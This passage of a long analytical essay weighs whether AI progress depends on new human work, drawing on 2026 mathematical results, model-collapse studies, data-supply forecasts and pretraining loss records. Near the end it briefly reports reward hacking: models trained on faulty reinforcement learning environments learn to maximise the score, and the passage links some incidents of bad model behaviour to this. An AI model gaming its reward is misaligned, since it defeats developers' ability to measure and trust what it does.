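Liu and colleagues recommend improving the proposer and checker at the same pace as the solver, giving the model more capacity as it improves, and letting it look for outside information. Relying on outside information would again make the model dependent on a supply of it, though that supply could come from experiments or other environments as well as from new human writing. Their experiments, which they describe as diagnostic, show that this kind of self-play can run out of useful tasks, but not that it necessarily will.

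### The mathematics of 2026

The experiments above mostly used small models and problems with known answers. In 2026, AI systems solved problems in mathematics and computer science that had been open for decades. Mathematics suits this kind of system because it has a very strict verifier. In the language Lean, an author writes a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step.

OpenAI's October 2026 post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company's models found the proof on October 18, and a Lean version followed the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle, and people had proved it in three dimensions only in 2025.

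The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is especially useful for testing the dependence thesis, because the human sources tended to favor the hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to decide whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods are faster, but according to the hypothesis every method takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c above zero. If c were 0.1, the time would still double with every ten extra variables.

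Anthropic's October 2026 paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* gives a method that beats every such bound. The larger the puzzle, the more variables must be added to double the running time. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI published its own refutation, with a proof checked in Lean, on October 26. Computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in his October post *The Exponential Time Refutation* that other researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

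People had supplied the puzzle, the hypothesis, the definition of an algorithm's running time and decades of papers about all three. They also built the models and the proof checker, but the system produced the algorithm. Many published results assumed the hypothesis, so a model that only reproduced the prevailing view in its training text would have ruled out such an algorithm.

An AI also answered the invariant subspace problem in December. The problem concerns operators, rules that turn each vector in a space into another vector. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a standard setting for quantum mechanics, has an invariant subspace smaller than the whole space. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant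 subspace problem?*, a December 2026 article in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator without one. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Again, people had done some of the groundwork. In the 1970s and 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without invariant subspaces on other kinds of infinite-dimensional space. A model trained on the mathematical literature could have learned from their constructions, but nobody had built such an operator on Hilbert space.

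These cases are part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. AI helped cause a surge in which 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The ranking measures how much attention a problem gets, not how difficult it is, but many able people have tried the well-known problems. The post also tests the idea that AI succeeds mainly by searching for counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

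The 2026 results go beyond what the human sources had done, so premise 2 of the argument for the dependence thesis is false, at least for mathematics. A defender of ceiling dependence could reply that all these proofs follow from axioms people wrote down, or that people would have found the proofs eventually. Both may be true, but a ceiling defined that way is so high that it hardly limits anybody, as the example of special relativity showed.

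Origin dependence remains, because the models behind these proofs learned mathematics from human writing. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but nobody has shown that a system could reach such results in mathematics without human writing. Standard dependence also remains, in a limited form. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to make sure that the statement matches the original question. People also decided which questions were worth asking, and the list of 100 problems reflects their interests. Once people have fixed the statement and the axioms, however, no person needs to judge the proof.

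### Where no program can check the answer

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. No program can determine whether a history of the French Revolution is a good one, whether a company should enter a new market, or which of two promising theories a laboratory should pursue. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals for self-improving systems currently apply only where answers are easy to check.

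Developers can use human judges in such fields, or a reward model that imitates them, but the system then learns to produce what the judges prefer. If the judges can't recognize an unusually good answer, training won't reward it, so their judgment can limit how good the system becomes. No professional scored AlphaGo Zero's play, so it could adopt corner sequences that no professional would have recommended.

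Su and colleagues tried to do without a verifier. They rewarded one model for generating text from which a second model learned a lot, as measured by epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure. The second model then did better on a set of language tests than one that had learned from ordinary generated text. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the text is true, and a consistent set of falsehoods could have plenty of structure. The method may produce better training material, but it can't establish which answers are right.

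In other fields, real-world results do show whether an attempt worked, but getting them is slow or expensive. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, whereas a trial of a new drug takes years, and no one can run millions of trials that begin with random treatments. Some mistakes also can't be undone. Zhu and colleagues warn that agents trained only on final success may take worse individual steps and rely on correcting them later, which is dangerous if a step transfers money or deletes a database.

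David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect future AI agents to learn mostly from their own actions over months or years. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that imitation alone can't take AI beyond human ability and that high-quality human data is running out. They expect rewards to come from measured outcomes, such as exam scores, energy use or the strength of a new material, instead of a person's opinion of a proposed answer.

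Silver and Sutton support this with an argument that resembles Simons's chain of models. They suggest that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. Simons concludes from his chain that machines need a richer society to learn from, whereas Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent has to test its ideas against the world, because that is how people replaced each of these ways of thinking with the next.

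The results of 2026, which came after the essay, support it where answers can be checked easily and exactly. The evidence is much thinner for the slow and messy problems that Silver and Sutton also have in mind. Their proposal also keeps people involved. They suggest that a user could set a broad goal, such as getting fitter, which the system could turn into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's feedback could then correct the reward over time. Such an agent might discover a training method that no coach knows. But it might also get someone with an injured knee to walk more when she needs to rest, and she would then have to tell it that the reward no longer matches what she wants.

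## What happens when models learn from other models' output

The usual evidence for premise 3, that later systems get worse without new human work, is model collapse, in which models that learn from earlier models' output lose variety and accuracy. *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence*, the York University post, compares it to the "error catastrophe" discussed in research on the origin of life, in which repeated copying without correction does more and more damage. Researchers can easily produce model collapse in an experiment, but whether it supports premise 3 depends on what causes and prevents it.

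### How copying loses variety

Suppose a word makes up one in every 10,000 words of English, and a model has learned this frequency exactly. The model writes 10,000 words, and its successor learns only from those. The chance that the rare word doesn't appear among them is

0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the successor takes its vocabulary only from this sample, it will never produce the missing word, and neither will any model after it. The word appears at least twice in about 26% of samples, and its average number of appearances stays at one. But it can still disappear in a later round, and it can't return once it has, so the chance that it is gone rises to about 53% after two rounds and 63% after three. Rare words disappear first, because a word ten times as common as this one has less than one chance in 20,000 of vanishing in the first round.

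*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows that after enough rounds of such a loop, a single item fills the whole sample. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its share at the start.

Numbers lose variety too. Suppose a model describes people's heights with a bell curve and draws 100 heights from it. Its successor fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the curve that makes those heights most probable. Because the true average is unknown, the fit measures the spread of the heights around their own average, which makes the spread look slightly too small. On average, the new variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 99% of the previous one. After 100 such rounds, 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the variance is left, which makes the curve about 40% narrower.

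A statistician can correct this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100, so that the variance is right on average. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero, because random rises and falls of the same percentage don't cancel out. For example, a variance that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends up 4% lower.

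### Replacing the old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a paper in *Nature*. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. For every stretch of 64 tokens in those articles, the model then wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on this dataset, used it to produce another, and repeated the process.

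Researchers tested successive generations of a language model, each trained on the previous one's output, on real articles. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations, which means that the model went from being as unsure of the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones to as if it were choosing among 28. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with more about architecture, while the generation 9 model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails.

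In a second version, Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, and performance fell only slightly. They concluded that developers need to preserve the original data and keep collecting new data that language models did not generate.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping all earlier training data. In one arrangement, each model's output replaced the previous training data. In the other, the data accumulated, so each model trained on the original data and everything earlier models had produced. They pretrained series of small GPT-2 and Llama 2 models on short children's stories, and ran similar tests with models of molecules and images. Error rose steadily when data were replaced and levelled off when they accumulated.

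They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to noisy points. Each model generates new points around its own line, and the next model fits a line to those. Every fit adds a new random error to the one it inherits. Let E be the expected squared error of the first model, which learned from real data, and suppose that all the batches are the same size. If new points replace the old ones, the error after n fits is

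nE.

If the points accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data. Its random error therefore moves the line only 1/n as far and adds only 1/n² as much to the squared error. The total is

E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

After ten fits, the error is 10E if new data replaces the old and about 1.55E if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²/6 times E, or about 1.64E, however many fits follow. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) cites later work claiming that this limit holds for models in general.

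In this proof, people supply no data after the first batch. If the proof describes real systems even roughly, an endless series of models could learn from machine output without getting much worse, as long as each one also had the original data. Premise 3 would then be false as a general claim.

But the training set grows in every round, and so does the cost of training. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, therefore compared three arrangements. Replacing the data led to collapse in all their tests. Accumulating the data and training on all of it kept the models stable, even though the original data became a smaller and smaller share of the total. When the data accumulated but each model trained on a fixed-size sample of it, the models slowly got worse. After nine rounds of equal size, the original data would make up only a tenth of such a sample. Stability therefore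 seems to depend on how much original data a model sees, not on that data's share of the total.

Vu and colleagues think the third arrangement is closest to what AI companies do, since developers reuse old sources, add new web pages and have limited computing power. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that deleting all earlier data, as many well-known experiments do, is unrealistic. A company can also give its old human text extra weight instead of sampling at random, if it can identify that text. Human text is harder to identify among pages collected since chatbots became popular, and Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies with older collections have a lasting advantage.

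Two theoretical results are less reassuring. *Strong Model Collapse* reports that as little as one synthetic item per thousand can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Similarly, if one in every thousand height measurements comes from a ruler that reads 10 centimetres too high, taking more measurements reduces the random error in the estimated average, but the estimate stays a tenth of a millimetre too high. An error that small hardly matters, but the error from worse synthetic data could matter a great deal. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) shows that models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data falls to zero, but only under certain conditions. Without these conditions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast, even with the original data still in the training set.

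Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means, and *Position* counts eight definitions in the literature. Under the definition in *Strong Model Collapse*, a model that stops improving as its training set grows has collapsed, even if its successors are no worse. Premise 3 is that the successors will be worse, which requires stronger evidence.

### Bigger models

OPT-125m is tiny by current standards. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* with 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens, either without a prompt or starting from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. It then continued its pretraining on those billion tokens, with no human text mixed in.

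By the third round, average scores on six tests had fallen in every condition. The smaller model's average fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger model's from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Selecting text by how predictable it was to the model brought no improvement. In a separate comparison, one round of training on a billion tokens of real text raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3. One round on its own output lowered the larger model's average to 64.5. The training procedure itself therefore probably did not cause the declines.

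These losses are small, and three rounds are too few to tell whether they would have continued or levelled off. Nakamura and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the synthetic text with the original training data. When the smaller model wrote without a prompt, GPT-4o chose the real text in 86% of cases in the first round and 98% in the third. The text's measured diversity had no consistent relation to test scores. Poor quality may therefore have contributed more to the losses than reduced diversity did, at least over so few rounds.

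In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran longer chains to see which parts of language disappear first. They used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and Mistral models. In each of ten rounds, a model wrote 50,000 passages and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, so only the text passed from one generation to the next.

The rarest quarter of the sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions disappeared early, while simple statements survived. The models also made English more regular. By the third round they had replaced "wrung" with "wringed", but "went" mostly survived all ten rounds, as one would expect of a much more common word.

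Guo and colleagues also scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, for instance whether sentences about giving somebody a present all followed the same pattern. In the LLaMA-2 chain, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three rounds and then dropped to 0.31 by the tenth, so a developer who stopped after three rounds might have thought the training was working.

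Guo and colleagues then tried to prevent the decline with filters. Keeping a random 70% of the passages made no difference. They also had a larger language model score the passages on whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether they were consistent, and whether a summary preserved their meaning. Keeping the top-scoring 70% held the structure score at 0.48 and limited the loss of irregular verb forms to about 15%, compared with 43% without a filter.

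The York post cites this study to argue for human supervision, but a machine did the filtering, and the filter added no human writing to the training text. The evaluating model had learned from human text, though, and the researchers chose its three tests. The filter also slowed the loss of irregular verbs but did not stop it. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a person can keep such a loop from degrading.

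### How little outside information is enough?

Work by Jangjoo and colleagues drew attention when it was published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026 because it suggested that almost any contact with the outside world can prevent collapse. They studied exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. They found that a loop of pure maximum likelihood collapses, but that adding a single outside data point in each round can prevent this, however much machine-generated data accompanies it. In some of these models, it is enough to use a prior, which is an assumption built into the fitting procedure about which parameter values are plausible.

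Suppose, for example, that a model repeatedly estimates a coin's chance of heads from a large number of its own simulated tosses. Sooner or later it will produce only heads or only tails, and its estimate will then stop changing. If each round also includes one toss of the real coin, a model that has been producing only heads will eventually get a tail and revise its estimate.

However, the model does not necessarily become accurate. For a fair coin and one real toss per round, the formula in *Lost in Retraining* implies that in the long run the model's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. With ten real tosses per round, the estimate is within about 11 percentage points of the truth two thirds of the time, and with a hundred, within about 3.5 points. One real observation per round can keep a model from getting stuck, but keeping it close to the truth takes many more,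 which may explain why *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) describes small, fixed proportions of real data as insufficient.

How the model produces its output also matters. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) considers a model that favours its most probable outputs, as language models do at a low temperature. A single output almost always takes over the dataset eventually, even if a limited amount of outside data is added in each round.

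King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) states that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but in the paper itself the result depends on the model, the prior and the source of the data. The researchers had found a similar effect in one kind of simple neural network but had not yet tested larger networks.

Press reports went further. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* described the outside data point as "human-made", and Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* concluded that the machines "still need us". The mathematics only requires the point to come from outside the loop. Jangjoo and colleagues do identify that source as human writing for language models, but a thermometer reading would work just as well in a weather model.

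### Does it have to be new human work?

A training loop needs outside input to stay accurate, but premise 3 makes the stronger claim that this input must be new human work. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 book, gives the usual advice to keep "anchoring the corpus with real human data", though that data can be very old.

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) tested this with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The models were simple programs that predict each word from the two before it. Each trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks, some taken from the book and the rest written by the previous model. The table shows the results after twelve rounds, averaged over five runs. Rare words are those outside the thousand most common, and a higher perplexity means worse predictions of Darwin's text.

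| Training text in each round | Rare words kept | Perplexity compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Model output only | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% from the book | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% from the book | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% from the book | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All text from every earlier round | 100% | 1.3 times |
| Model output, a random half kept | 20% | 7.7 times |
| Model output, the half most like the book kept | 2% | 11.2 times |

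The arithmetic of missing words predicted the share of rare words kept in the first four rows to within three percentage points at every round. Biologists use the same arithmetic to describe how small populations lose genes. Le calls the text from the book "fresh", but Darwin had already written all of it. Existing text was enough because the models' only subject was the book, which did not change.

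The "real" data need not come from people. The original children's stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used came from TinyStories, a collection written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This stable source outside the loop still kept the later models from drifting.

An archive can't help with facts that change, and here premise 3 has better support. Le describes the long-run share of facts that a series of models gets right as

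q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)),

where φ is the chance that fresh data supply a fact, σ is the chance that copied text passes it on, and u is the chance that it changes between rounds. If φ is 0.3, σ is 0.9 and nothing changes, the models hold 81% of the facts. If a fifth of the facts change in each round, they hold only 60%. Without fresh data, the share falls towards zero unless copying is perfect and nothing ever changes.

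Le tested this by training OPT-125m on sentences about 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities. When nobody moved and 30% of the text was fresh, models that kept their parameters from round to round named the right city for 65% of the people. When 40% of the people moved between rounds, this fell to 28%, and the models named a former city for another 21%. Models trained only on current text named the right city for 52% to 55% of the people, regardless of how many moved.

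Even perfect copying therefore fails in a changing world, because it preserves statements that are no longer true. The remedy is new information, which in this experiment came from a program, not a person. The program inserted the current names and cities into sixteen sentence patterns. An up-to-date population register could supply the same information about real people, and instruments already record temperatures, share prices and the positions of ships. But no instrument records why a mayor resigned, so a model can learn this only if somebody finds out and reports it.

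Other models can also be an outside source. Vu and colleagues studied several companies that each train on shared public data, their own private data, and web pages that contain the output of all their models. They found that the models become more alike and that a model can gain from the other companies' private data without seeing it. For example, if one company has a collection of mathematics problems, its model's writing on the web can pass some of that knowledge to a rival's model.

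Learning from other models' output helps each model, but the data processing inequality implies that the group cannot gain information about the world by exchanging text. If all the companies stopped collecting data about the world, their models could share the information they already had, but could not learn who had moved house since then.

A verifier also helps by removing wrong answers before the next model learns from them, but it can only select from the attempts it receives. If the models no longer produce an unusual method, the verifier can't bring it back. Le cites evidence that repeated self-training can narrow a model's output even while its answers remain correct. So a developer who uses a verifier may also need an archive to preserve variety.

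### The people who design the filters

Defenders of the thesis can reply that every remedy still depends on people. The York post argues that when a language model relies on a proof checker such as Lean, "the intelligence is again inherited from the people who designed the rules". Nakamura and colleagues similarly attribute other researchers' success with self-training to "human-designed, strategic synthetic pipelines that inject external intelligence". They didn't test any such pipeline but inferred this from the failure of the simple method, which is plausible.

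The reply accurately describes current practice. OpenAI, for example, aimed some of its synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra at subjects and languages where suitable material was scarce. Someone also has to know which filter to use, because a sensible-sounding one can do harm. In Le's experiment with Darwin's book, keeping the half of the output that most resembled the book removed nearly all the rare words, because rare words are unlike most of the text. OPT-125m kept 57% of its rare words when Le retained a random half of its output, but only 5% when he retained the half to which the model assigned the highest probability.

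But the reply defends a different claim from premise 3, which is about supply dependence. A proof checker is a case of origin dependence, and of standard dependence in the limited sense that people fixed its rules. Its designers did their work once, and the program would keep checking proofs just as well if human knowledge later declined.

The York post makes a better point when it says that people are needed for "maintaining" standards as well as establishing them. Many standards, unlike the rules of logic, need a lot of maintenance. A medical text filter built in 2026 would, by 2030, approve advice that doctors had abandoned and reject the advice that replaced it. Someone would have to run the new trials, judge their results and update the filter, and at present people do most of that work.

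## How much human work the making of frontier models still uses

If new models could improve only as fast as people wrote new text for them, progress should slow once developers have used most of the text there is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has forecast when they might run out. Its paper *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, after discounting poor text and allowing for developers to train on good text more than once. Epoch AI's summary gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. This could happen sooner if they "overtrained" their models, which means training a small model on an unusually large amount of text so that it is both capable and cheap to run.

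### Has the text run out?

The forecast period has now begun, and a rough calculation suggests that some leading developers are still well short of the limit. A training run takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By a common rule of thumb, it makes the best use of its computing power with about 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained in this way on all 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and would need

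6 × (15 × 10¹²) × (300 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, covers a December disclosure by two of Anthropic's founders. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. By the same rule, a run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. An overtrained model with 200 tokens per parameter would use about 58 trillion, still only a fifth of the stock.

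OpenAI is harder to compare because its figure for GPT-6 Astra, more than 10 trillion tokens, is only a minimum. Its use of synthetic data to fill gaps suggests that some fields run short of data well before the total supply runs out.

Developers may therefore not yet have faced a general shortage, which makes 2026 a weaker test of supply dependence than the forecast suggested. But the year is still a test of the cruder idea that capability follows the amount of new human writing. People presumably did not start writing several times faster in 2026, so a sharp acceleration in AI progress would need another cause.

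### What the loss record measures

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that training a predictor on a very large body of data produces the intelligence that most other techniques only harness. The loss is the average penalty per token described earlier, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which is the same uncertainty as choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, which corresponds to about 2.1 tokens.

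METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

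Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises two doubts about the measurement. The test set is small, and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later acceleration look bigger. Still, Anthropic's models show a similar pattern on a different test set. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. The loss fell to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, 0.237 for the later Claude Fable 5.2, and 0.225 for an unreleased internal model in November. METR finds the acceleration less clear in Anthropic's data, partly because Anthropic's loss had been falling more steadily before 2026.

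So pretraining did not stall as the supposed shortage approached. However, more computing power, a better design, cleaner text or more text could each explain the falling loss, and some of that text may be new human work.

Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes a model capable. It measures how well a model predicts the next token, not how often it completes a task, as Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits on AI development. The table shows part of the reason by setting OpenAI's loss figures beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which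 combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

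In 2026 the mismatch reversed. The loss began to fall much faster, but according to Techkoll, METR found no matching change in the trend of two broad capability indices. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer, which would affect the indices but not the loss. "Seven times faster" refers to predicting OpenAI's code, so it doesn't show a sevenfold acceleration in what models can do.

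In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress comes from outside pretraining by comparing open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Capability scores among these models still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for leading companies' closed models, which he thinks is far from certain, about half of recent progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining.

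That matters for the dependence thesis because post-training uses far less human writing than pretraining does, and much of it relies on verifiers. The gains seem to be concentrated where verifiers work best. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported that progress had sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it, so a change might have been hard to detect.

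### Better algorithms or better data?

According to 机器之心, Kaplan also claims in the same December post that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it is now the main source of growth in capabilities, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

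Although algorithms are not human writing, this does not settle the matter against the thesis, because "algorithmic progress" in this field usually means any reduction in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, including reductions that come from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore calls the term a bit of a misnomer. Its best guess is that the computing power needed falls about tenfold a year, with a range of twofold to fiftyfold.

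Algorithms alone can't easily explain even the middle of that range. Nearly six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a tenfold annual gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that. One explanation, which the author takes from the researcher Beren Millidge, is that most of the gain came from data. Developers have replaced uncurated web pages with heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about.

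The other explanation is that a few inventions become more valuable as training runs grow. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The author thinks both explanations are partly true but isn't sure that either accounts for the numbers. Some studies tried to exclude synthetic data and still found very rapid progress.

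Even if better data accounts for most of the gain, developers don't necessarily need a growing supply of human work, because they can filter old web pages more carefully or have a model rewrite them. They can also pay experts to produce new material, which would be evidence of supply dependence. Kaplan's statement compares algorithms with computing power, so we can't use it to work out how much each of these methods contributed.

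### Where people still come in

Developers' spending on new human work is the clearest sign that they still want it. Epoch AI cites revenue of more than $1 billion at Surge AI, which hires people to write and rate training data, and thinks its rival Scale AI was probably of similar size. Epoch AI puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars.

These are large sums, but they buy the time of relatively few people. At $100 an hour, a billion dollars would pay for ten million hours, or about 5,000 specialists working full time for a year. Even several times that number would be a tiny fraction of the people whose writing is on the web. A developer that relies on a few thousand chemists, lawyers and programmers depends on human work much more narrowly than Simons describes, although those specialists learned their subjects from other people.

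Some of the money goes on reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or computer systems in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. An environment for accounting might contain a company's invoices, a spreadsheet program and a check that the final balance is right. Once somebody has built it, a model can practise in it millions of times with almost no human work per attempt, but a mistake in the scoring affects every attempt. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of these environments, and Kaplan links some recent incidents of bad model behaviour to faulty environments. A model trained hard on a badly designed reward learns to maximise the score. This is mainly standard dependence, because someone has to notice that the score no longer measures what the developer wanted.

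Developers also pay for access to existing writing. The training summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic mention such material but give no prices or amounts. A licence for a newspaper's archive is weak evidence that models depend on a continuing supply of new human work, since the reporters have already written the articles.

Frontier models still need new human writing, such as the next issue of a newspaper, for facts that change after their training data ends. OpenAI's crawler was still collecting pages for GPT-6 Astra in May 2026, but a model cannot learn from those pages who won an election in June, however efficient training becomes. This is the human contribution to frontier models that is least likely to end, although a search tool can supply the news to a finished model without retraining.

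Synthetic data is the main substitute for new human text. Villalobos and colleagues named it as one way to keep improving models after the stock of human text runs out, along with learning from other kinds of data and using text more efficiently. It is hard to establish how far synthetic data has already replaced human writing, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses how much of its training text is synthetic.

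An older example in Epoch AI's post shows why distillation is attractive. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the output of a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the computing power used to train the original, and nobody had to write anything new. But DistilBERT was still slightly worse than the larger model, so distillation better explains how companies can reproduce an ability with less computing power than how the best models improve. To improve the best models, developers need new training methods or, as the experiments on model collapse showed, a way to separate good output from bad.

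### Who does the research

New methods have so far come mostly from human researchers. This reliance on researchers is separate from the need for human data. AlphaZero, for example, learned without any human games, but people invented its training method. If AI systems also took over the work of inventing methods, progress could continue without new human ideas about AI, even if the models still relied on human reporters for news.

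AI already does much of the routine work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October, covered in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. It reported that AI also wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

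The two figures are compatible, because an engineer who types one sentence of instructions and accepts 500 lines from a model has contributed to a change that AI wrote. The 88% measures how often people take part, not how much of the work they do. DeepMind also reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. But at the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

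People matter most in deciding what to work on. In one project described by Anthropic, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 in computing costs. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

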